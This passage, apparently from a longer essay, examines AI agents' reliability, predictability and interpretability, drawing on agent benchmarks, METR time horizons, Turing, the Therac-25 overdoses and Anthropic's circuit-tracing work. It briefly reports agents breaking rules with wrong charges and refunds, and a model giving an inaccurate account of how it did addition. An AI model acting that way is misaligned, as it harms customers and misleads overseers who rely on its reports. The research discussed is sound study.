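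The researchers measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaged the results over all tasks. An agent that solves the same 60 per cent of tasks every time scores 1. An agent that solves every task three times out of five is equally accurate but scores only (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Only the first agent's user can learn which tasks not to give it. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with failing tools, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

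The confidence ratings gave mixed results. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 70 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify its failures. Its Brier score is 0.21, the same as for the biased coin. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both benchmarks. They also discriminated better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than older ones. Rating should have been easier than predicting, since each agent had already finished the task and had the full record of its work.

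Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so this may not hold for other kinds of work. They also consider the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that never fails, but point out that current models are far from that, and that two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

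They kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. The most common were incorrect charges and refunds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures doing little harm and a few being catastrophic. A customer-service manager who knows that an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of conversations still doesn't know whether she is risking a small refund or the exposure of her customers' data.

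### Half the time or nearly always

The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

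On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter, by an amount that depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 137 minutes the odds of success are 1 to 1. If, for illustration, each doubling of task length halves the odds, the 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, would be a quarter as long, or 34 minutes. The 99% horizon, where the odds are 99 to 1, would be less than a minute and a half. A more gradual fall would make the gaps wider. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would need something like a 99% horizon, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives none, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

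An agent with a 50 per cent success rate can still be predictable on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An observer who knows only the average has a Brier score of 0.25. If she knew which group each task belonged to, her score would be at most 0.25/3, or 0.083. Most of the unpredictability would then come from her ignorance about the tasks rather than from chance in the agent. But these results may overstate the agent's regularity, because METR normally runs each task six times, and a task with a true success rate of 90 per cent would produce six successes out of six more than half the time.

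Horizons have since grown. In January, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on a larger set of tasks, although it corrected an error in its method that March. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, so the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are also getting longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR uses "reliability" to mean how often models succeed, while Rabanser and colleagues try to measure how regular and foreseeable a model's results are apart from its accuracy, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

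### A stronger player's moves

An amateur who plays chess against a champion can be almost certain of losing without knowing any of the champion's moves in advance. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above her opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game on average, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 rating points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. But the amateur can't predict what the champion would play in every position, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and be just as strong.

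In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes." He then offers a proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

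The argument shows only that no unaided person can predict what such a system will do in every situation as fast as the system does it. A person may still be able to predict some of its decisions, as a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Someone with a copy of a deterministic chess program can also run it to find the next move without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together are as smart as the program, but then his proof no longer applies to people who have computers. An observer can also learn a system's habits without acquiring its skill. If she has watched a program open a thousand games with the same move, she can predict its next opening move even if she can't play well enough to beat it.

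Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He says that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible, and that people can often foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. But he also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, which the proof doesn't establish. A programmer can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move without being able to predict any of the moves it will make. (He also cites Rice's theorem, but that leaves room for proofs about particular programs.)

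The chess case is a poor guide to today's agents. People can predict a chess engine's win because the rules fix its goal and its past games show how strong it is. An agent doing open-ended research has no such record of near-certain success. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose much the same types of action from one attempt to the next, but the outcome often changed.

Programs written by hand can also have this kind of unpredictability. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched and scored positions using rules that IBM engineers had largely written by hand. AlphaZero learned to play through training. According to Yampolskiy, the developers of both systems expected them to try to win but did not know which move they would make each turn.

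## Should machines be presumed predictable?

Someone who presses a button in a lift expects it to stop at that floor, even though she has never seen its control program. Most everyday machines justify this kind of trust. The descriptive presumption generalises from them: machines are normally predictable, so one that surprises people must be faulty.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She was writing about originality, but her remark also suggests that whoever gives a machine its orders should be able to predict what it will do, since it does only what people know how to order.

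In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing pointed out that Lovelace did not write "only". He explained why the word matters in a BBC radio talk the next year. A machine can only do what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but people can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. Turing agreed that Lovelace had described how people were then using computers. Mathematicians planned each calculation in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen. But he did not think this practice showed the limits of what computers could do.

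In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing imagined a machine that sometimes altered its own instructions. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might be getting the results its makers wanted, and much more efficiently. In that case, he said, nobody would have foreseen its progress when they set it up.

In 1950, Turing reported that machines often took him by surprise. He blamed himself, because he calculated hastily, or assumed that two voltages were equal and later forgot the assumption. But he thought that anyone who dismissed these surprises as mere carelessness was wrongly assuming that a person who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Working out consequences takes effort, and undecidability and chaos can make some of them impossible to work out, even for a careful person who knows every rule.

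Turing accepted that computers are predictable in principle. His example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a lever holds it still. With three positions and two lever settings, a table of six entries gives every next position. The Manchester computer also had a definite next state for every state and input, but Turing put the number of states at about 2 to the power of 165,000, a number with about 50,000 digits, so nobody could write out its table. He had written a small program for that computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier replies. Turing had the program and could have worked out any reply, given time, so its predictability depended on the observer.

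Turing also thought that people who say machines never make mistakes are confusing errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, with errors of conclusion, which are false outputs from a machine that is working properly. A spam filter that marks a friend's message as spam has made an error of conclusion, which replacing the hardware won't fix.

In the 1947 lecture, Turing went further: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He drew on theorems about certain logical systems, which show that no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. Any machine given this task must sometimes either answer wrongly or give no answer. Turing asked people to allow machines the blunders that they allow mathematicians. A fallible machine can still be predictable. The Miller–Rabin test sometimes mistakes a composite number for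 a prime, but its users know an upper limit on how often this happens.

Turing came closest to describing a trained network when he proposed teaching a machine by rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, people try to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which he said they manage only "with a struggle". Programmers have to work to find orderly programs because, as Turing added, most of the programs that someone could put into a computer would make it do things that look senseless or random.

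Turing also suggested why so many people expect otherwise. They see thousands of machines in their lives, each with a narrow purpose and little variety in its behaviour, and conclude that all machines must be like that. In the same way, English children who have met only English speakers may decide that everybody speaks English. The passenger has good reason to trust the lift because she has long experience of lifts, but she can infer little from that experience about a different kind of machine.

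### Wiener and Samuel

Within ten years a machine could learn from experience, and two experts disagreed in the journal *Science* about what this showed. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Arthur Samuel had written a program at IBM that learned to play checkers.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He explained that the simplest game-playing programs score each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and mobility, each with a fixed weight. A learning program stops from time to time, goes over the record of past games and looks for the weights that best match the games it won, then plays on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs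 could clearly beat the people who had programmed them.

Wiener's main worry was time. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but if the machine works faster than they do, they may understand it only after it has done damage. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier.

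Samuel replied that September that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions a machine seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He does not seem to have changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his undated comments on another of Wiener's papers, he called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with some of Wiener's later ones, including the 1960 article.

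Samuel's claim about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener's claim about what people know of it, and when, can both be true. A move in checkers can follow strictly from the rules Samuel wrote and the games the program has played, and still surprise him. His argument is a good reason to hold programmers responsible for what their machines do, but it does not show that they can foresee it. It is even less help with a modern network, where what people "put in" includes millions of examples that nobody has read.

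Wiener overstated his case when he wrote that these programs escape their makers' effective control, since he could also identify and explain their main weakness. They played the end of a game clumsily because most of them used the same strategy throughout, and that strategy works better when the board has many pieces than when it has few. An opponent could exploit this weakness without being able to predict individual moves.

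### A small program and six overdoses

Even if learning machines are set aside, large written programs are a problem for the descriptive presumption that machines are normally predictable. The blogger jfischoff, in *Neural Networks Are For Hacking*, describes how programming moved from small algorithms that people could prove correct to large systems with no specification, which people can understand only by watching them run. The computer scientist George Candea, in *Predictable Software* (2004), gives some of the reasons. Programmers leave, and their successors change code they don't understand. Users also run software in ways its designers never imagined, and so reach parts that nobody has tested well.

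Small programs can also surprise their makers. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. A single programmer had developed its software over several years. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

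Two of the accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, and the X-ray setting used a much stronger beam. An operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she finished the correction within that time, part of the program did not register it. This was a race condition, and slower typists never triggered it. The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program skipped a safety check whenever a certain counter was zero, and because the counter could not go above 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass.

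AECL had in effect written the descriptive presumption into its safety analysis. The analysis allowed for faults in the computer's hardware but left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It also noted that software does not wear out. In Turing's terms, the company prepared for errors of functioning but not for errors of conclusion. After the first accident in Tyler, its engineers told the clinic that the machine could not give an overdose. The clinic put the machine back into use, and a second patient received a fatal dose within a few weeks of the first accident.

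The fault triggered by the quick correction was also present in an older model, the Therac-20. There it only blew fuses, because separate circuits monitored the beam and shut it off. AECL left some of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20 was more predictable, although its program was no better.

### Predictability as something engineers add

In his paper, Candea argues more generally that software tends to work well as long as it receives the inputs and resources its designers expected, and can fail chaotically when it doesn't. One version of the Apache web server lost 80 bytes of memory every time a request contained a blank line. This hardly mattered in normal use, but an attacker who sent 12.5 million blank lines, about as much data as a few photographs, could use up a gigabyte. Apache would then crash, and on one version of Linux a second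 fault froze the whole machine about half the time.

Even harmless inputs can bring a system down if their rate rises too quickly. On the morning of September 11, 2001, requests for CNN's front page rose from 1,400 to 3,800 a second within 15 minutes, and the site collapsed. It came back a few hours later, and Candea puts the estimated peak for that day at more than 30,000 requests a second. He says the system could have handled the peak but could not adapt quickly enough to the rise.

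Candea's remedy is to give programs the conditions they were designed for. An electrical fuse protects a circuit by cutting off excessive current, and a software "fuse" would reject any input that is too long, of the wrong kind or too sudden. Other safeguards would stop a program that uses too much memory, or one whose output breaks a stated rule. Builders of bridges and circuits can rely on the laws of physics, but Candea says software engineers have to write and enforce their own laws.

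Making a system more predictable can make it slower on average. Suppose a website takes 6 seconds on average to recover from a failure, with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, and users give up after 8. If the recovery times follow a bell curve, about one recovery in five takes too long. Candea would prefer a site that always takes exactly 8 seconds, because no user would wait past the limit. His paper is a proposal, and he did not test whether fuses and guards would make existing systems as dependable as he hoped. But his examples of failure show that the same program can be predictable under one set of conditions and unpredictable under another.

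The descriptive presumption therefore fails as a general claim about machines, but a machine is usually predictable if people designed it to be, tested it and keep it within the conditions they tested. Someone can rely on a machine to be predictable if she has evidence that people have done this, but not merely because it is a machine.

### Why a departure might need a reason

The best defence of the normative presumption, which doesn't depend on how machines usually behave, starts with people's need to plan around them. A driver judges the gap to the next car by how her brakes normally respond. If a web server leaks memory at a steady rate, its operator can restart it at night, shortly before it would have failed, but if it leaks erratically, the operator has to buy spare machines or accept crashes during the day. Candea also cites psychological studies showing that people analyse problems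 badly under pressure, which is less of a problem when a failure always looks the same and staff can rehearse for it. In another study he cites, computer users were more productive and more satisfied when response times were predictable, even at five seconds, than when they varied.

People who plan around a machine usually cannot inspect it and had no say in its design. The person who chose the design usually knows more about how it might fail, and she gets much of the benefit if it does more or costs less. So if she replaces a predictable machine with a less predictable one, it is fair to ask her for a reason. If she doesn't have to give one, she keeps the benefit while others bear the harm when their plans no longer work.

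When courts presume that a computer was working, defendants may struggle to show that it wasn't. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed this rule, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on the basis of figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. This had been hard for the defendants to prove because the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records.

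A judge who presumes that a computer was working properly is relying on the descriptive presumption. This presumption relieved the Post Office of having to show that Horizon was predictable, which the normative presumption would have required.

### Stakes and alternatives

One objection is that a single rule for all machines is too crude, and the burden should depend on the stakes and the alternatives. If a program that suggests films makes a strange choice, someone wastes an evening at most, so it would be silly to demand a formal justification from its makers. Sometimes people even want to be surprised. A chess program that always played the same game would be a dull opponent. jfischoff considers both stakes and alternatives in saying that neural networks are useful where errors are tolerable and nobody can see how to write a direct algorithm.

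The objection confuses who must give a reason with how good the reason must be. In a criminal trial the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a claimant in a civil case has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. The standards differ, but in both trials the person who brings the case has to meet the standard. In the same way, the maker of a film program and the maker of a radiation machine could both owe a reason for unpredictability, even if "people enjoy the suggestions" is a good enough reason only for the film program.

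The difference between the two standards can be very large. If a new machine's true accident rate were 1 in 100, the chance of it completing 300 jobs without an accident would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Completing them is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. That may be enough for a spam filter, but for a machine that can kill a patient, a hospital might want the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 treatments without an accident. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose there. By the same arithmetic, that record could rule out only rates above about 0.6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but they can change simply because an operator gets faster with practice.

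Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it is here. If nobody presumes that the machine ought to be predictable, its clean record of 500 treatments may be enough to keep it running until someone proves that it is dangerous. If hospitals do presume this, its maker has to provide more than a short clean record. The maker could, for example, keep the separate circuits that shut off the beam.

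The point about alternatives is harder to answer, because waiting for evidence can also hurt people. Suppose a predictable machine injures 10 patients in every 10,000, and a less predictable one injures 2. If hospitals keep using the old machine while they wait for proof, every 10,000 treatments will cause eight avoidable injuries. Requiring near-certainty to overcome the presumption would keep bad old machines in use when better new ones were available. The evidence required should therefore depend on the harm of waiting as well as the harm of a mistake. If the only alternative does the job badly or not at all, the maker of a less predictable machine may not need much more reason than that.

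But a fair comparison also includes the option, often available, of using the new machine for fewer tasks or surrounding it with protections. AECL, for example, could have sold the Therac-25 with all the protections of its older model. A maker who could remove most of the unpredictability at little cost has no good reason to leave it in, however bad the older machines are.

The objection succeeds at the bottom of the scale. If nobody relies on predicting what a machine will do, or if its users have chosen to be surprised, its unpredictability upsets no one's plans and its maker owes no one an explanation. The normative presumption applies only where other people have to plan around the machine and stand to lose if they can't.

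### What six developers did

For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six developers at five companies about how they handled such questions. Two worked at a general software company, and the others in healthcare, the process industry, consulting and vehicles. All six worried that their systems might behave unpredictably, and the researchers concluded that developers saw some unpredictability as inevitable in machine learning.

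Their responses differed. The healthcare developer's team had removed some functions and narrowed the use of machine learning. The developer reported fewer unexplained results and said the team had so far been able to explain all the faulty ones. The consultant's system ran only in confined spaces. The developer in the process industry accepted a small chance of unpredictable behaviour, noting that statistical tools also make mistakes, and looked for the root cause when something went wrong. The vehicle developer tested the models before use, had backup systems ready and aimed for less harm than people cause in the same situation. The two developers at the software company planned to react to an incident and apologise, though one of them intended to draw up a proper plan.

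Some of these developers were willing to give up functions for predictability, and others were willing to accept a little unpredictability in return for other benefits. This is roughly what we would expect if the strength of the reason to prefer predictability should depend on the case. But six interviews cannot show that developers in general adjust to the stakes, and the researchers relied on what the developers told them. Even if most developers did adjust, that would not settle what they owe to other people.

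Vakkuri and colleagues report that the developers took steps to limit harm but left the main responsibility with the user, who was supposed to judge the system's suggestions critically. The developers also thought users did not know enough about technology to benefit from the technical details. But a factory worker who is not told when the suggestions tend to be wrong has little basis for judging them critically. If the argument from planning is right, the developer should provide this information, because she chose the less predictable system and can find out where it fails.

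So only the normative reading holds, and in a limited form. When other people have to plan around a machine, whoever makes it less predictable than a workable alternative owes them a reason. That reason should be stronger the more they stand to lose, and can be weaker the worse the alternatives are. The same requirement applies to trained networks and written programs, so AECL would have owed such a reason for the Therac-25.

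## Comprehensibility: what it takes to understand a program or a network

Comprehensibility is how far a person can follow why a system does what it does. The trainer of the three-number spam filter, for example, can explain in one sentence why it marked a friend's message as spam. The message used "free" six times, which outweighed the credit for a known sender. Comprehensibility differs from predictability, because a user may learn from experience which messages a filter will mark as spam without knowing why. Conversely, a child can follow the Collatz rule even though nobody can fully predict its results.

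Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people ask for an interpretable model when test scores leave out something they care about. An employer who uses a program to choose staff wants it to be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but has no formula for lawfulness or ethics. Lipton also found that researchers who call a model interpretable rarely define the word and use it to mean several different things. A person might understand a system by following its steps, knowing what its parts stand for, having a compact explanation of it, or being able to change its behaviour at will, and may manage one of these without the others.

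### Following the steps

In the strictest sense Lipton considers, a person understands a model if she can use its numbers to work through every calculation for an input in a reasonable time. The three-number filter easily meets this standard, since each score takes two multiplications and two additions. For a network with a billion weights, someone doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 years to process a single token.

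Systems built from readable rules can fail this test too. Suppose a filter runs 20 yes-or-no checks on each message, and each result determines the next check. Anyone can follow one message through in 20 steps, but the full tree has more than a million end points, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Lipton therefore argues that rule lists, decision trees and weighted sums are not inherently interpretable. A long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

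Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which are written programs.

Whether a large network is opaque by nature depends on what a person must know to understand it. If they must follow every multiplication, no unaided person will ever understand a large network, but by that standard nobody understands a computer-generated weather forecast either. If they only need to know what the main parts do and how they affect one another, the opacity may be temporary, and research could reduce it.

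### Meaning, compactness and control

Lipton's second test is whether each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A step in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which any doctor understands. But a number whose meaning seems clear can still mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on what other patient data the model uses.

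Suppose a study covers 1,000 old people, of whom 800 are vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, of whom 200 are. Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both groups, from 20 to 10 per cent among the old and from 2 to 1 per cent among the young. Yet 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model trained without age will therefore give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu. If the trainer adds age, the weight turns negative. Anyone can read the label "vaccinated" beside the weight, but interpreting the weight also requires knowing what the model leaves out.

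Even when every part has a clear meaning, there may be too many parts for anyone to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect any of them but cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description.

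Their example of a compact description is a strategy for tic-tac-toe. The game can go 255,168 different ways, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has no known equivalent. Even if they count only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 choices at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A piece of advice that eliminated half of them would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Authors of instructional books have long tried to reduce Go to rules, largely without success. (Whether every powerful system has to be like Go in this respect is a separate question.)

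The hundred lines of training code are a compact recipe for making the network, but they do not explain why it gives a particular photograph the label it does. Lillicrap and Kording agree that people understand the training procedure much better than the trained network. They suggest that a useful language for describing trained networks would let a programmer write a strong network without training it.

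The recipe does give people some control. According to Lillicrap and Kording, someone who knows the architecture, the objective and the learning rule can build variants for other tasks, whereas the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already performs. But this control is imprecise, because retraining can change other behaviour as well.

### Replacing the labels with random strings

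Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that models built from logic or probability seem easier to understand than neural networks to many people largely because the logic and probability models have labels. His example is a standard textbook model in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

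Suppose that in spring it rains on 30 per cent of days and the sprinkler runs on 20 per cent, independently of the rain, and that the pavement is wet on exactly the days when at least one of these happens. The chance of a wet pavement is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.3/0.44, or 0.68. If someone then learns that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain drops back to 0.3, because the sprinkler already explains the water. The model seems transparent because these results match common sense so well.

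Wentworth's test is to replace the labels with random strings. The season becomes "kpd", the sprinkler "qvx", the rain "tbm", the wet pavement "hzr" and the slipperiness "wfj". Then kpd affects qvx and tbm, either of which switches on hzr, which leads to wfj. If hzr is on, the chance of tbm is still 0.68, and it drops to 0.3 when qvx turns out to be on. A computer would run both versions identically, but a reader of the second cannot tell that it has anything to do with water. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect someone's sleep and so her work the next day.

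Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world. Finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees makes such a connection, but finding a variable named "tree" does not, because someone still has to check that the variable tracks trees. He suggests it may be lucky that neural networks are winning, since their parts at least have no labels to mislead people into thinking they know what the parts mean.

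The test takes away less understanding than Wentworth's title suggests. After the renaming, a reader no longer knows what the parts stand for, but she can still follow every step, describe the whole structure in a sentence and work out what would happen if she switched qvx off. One commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point about size. He thought it fair to call a network less interpretable if it needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers for a problem that takes a probability model 5, but said that people will understand neither if the network needs a quadrillion and the probability model a trillion. He thought it would have been more defensible for the title to say that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Another commenter doubted that the probability model would usually be much smaller. In his view, this happens only when people already understand the process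 well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model.

Other defenders of symbolic models point to large ones that people use and improve. The Unity game engine models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models light, and the GLEAMviz simulator models how epidemics spread. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, yet teams built it and can extend it. A label in such a system is some evidence of what the code does. A programmer would call a variable "friction" because she was writing the part that handles friction, and her colleagues would probably notice if it did something else. This answers Wentworth for software that people write, although labels can go out of date, but not for symbolic models that a computer builds from data, because nobody has vouched for their labels.

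Some words in a program can't be changed without changing what the program does. In the written spam filter, someone could rename every variable without affecting the results, but changing the word "free" would change which messages the filter catches. A reader who found that word and a list of email addresses could soon work out what the rest of the program was for. A language model offers similar clues because its input and output are words, and researchers rely heavily on these when they try to label its internal parts.

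### Finding parts in a language model

Neurons, the units of a network that each compute a weighted sum, are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to separate the concepts again. They trained a second network to imitate the main processing layers of the first. It had many more units, called features, and the training penalised it for using many at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, their largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

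The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it and the words it made more likely. Features tied to particular input or output words were the easiest to label, and the abstract ones in the middle layers were harder. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the next word. The graph describes a model built to imitate the original, so they tested it by strengthening or suppressing features inside the original model.

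Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They changed one intermediate step and foresaw the result, a degree of control that retraining does not offer.

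### How the model adds 36 and 59

In the most detailed account, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses parallel paths to answer the prompt "calc: 36+59=". A pupil would instead add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1, then add the tens.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit exactly. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and one for numbers ending in 9 together activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths combine near the end of the network. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is enough to choose 95 over 85 or 105.

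The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the network needs some such step. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Let g(a) be the contribution of the first digit and h(b) that of the second. A feature that detected "the sum is 5" in one step would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

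[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for one pair of endings avoids this problem, and a feature for the sum can take many such features as inputs.

The researchers tested the account by reversing the activity of features in the model. When they reversed the features for an ending of 6, the model answered 98, which fits the account because it has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for an ending of 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They warn readers not to put too much weight on such patterns.

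Lindsey and colleagues also found the pair feature active outside arithmetic, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This would be hard to explain if they had merely attached the label "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to an unrelated part of the model.

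*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a similar division of labour in other models, where some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and others mainly compute properties such as whether it is even or odd. That study describes the parts as waves of different frequencies, but Ameisen and colleagues found features that such waves do not describe, including one for numbers that begin with 95. The two studies describe the same general method but differ on how best to divide it into parts.

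When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph does not show this school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts but learned to add by a separate process. In general, a model's written reasoning can suggest what to look for inside it, but it misrepresents the internal process too often to be trusted as an account of it without an independent check.

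Even with addition, the researchers first mislabelled some features. Looking only at sample texts, they thought the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, so they could check the feature on all of them. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a feature for refusals would be much harder to detect. Wentworth's warning about labels therefore also applies to the labels that researchers add to networks.

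The account is also less compact than it sounds. In a smaller 18-layer model that Anthropic used for comparison, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition, which the school method covers in a few lines. Lillicrap and Kording wanted a good description to let people rebuild what it describes. The outline of two paths that meet is easy to remember, but nobody could use it to rebuild the network's arithmetic.

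### How much the accounts explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they add that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Ameisen and colleagues give more objective figures. Their imitation of the 18-layer model, running on its own, chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were too easy. The imitation of Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. None of these figures measures the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, and no one has a good measure of that.

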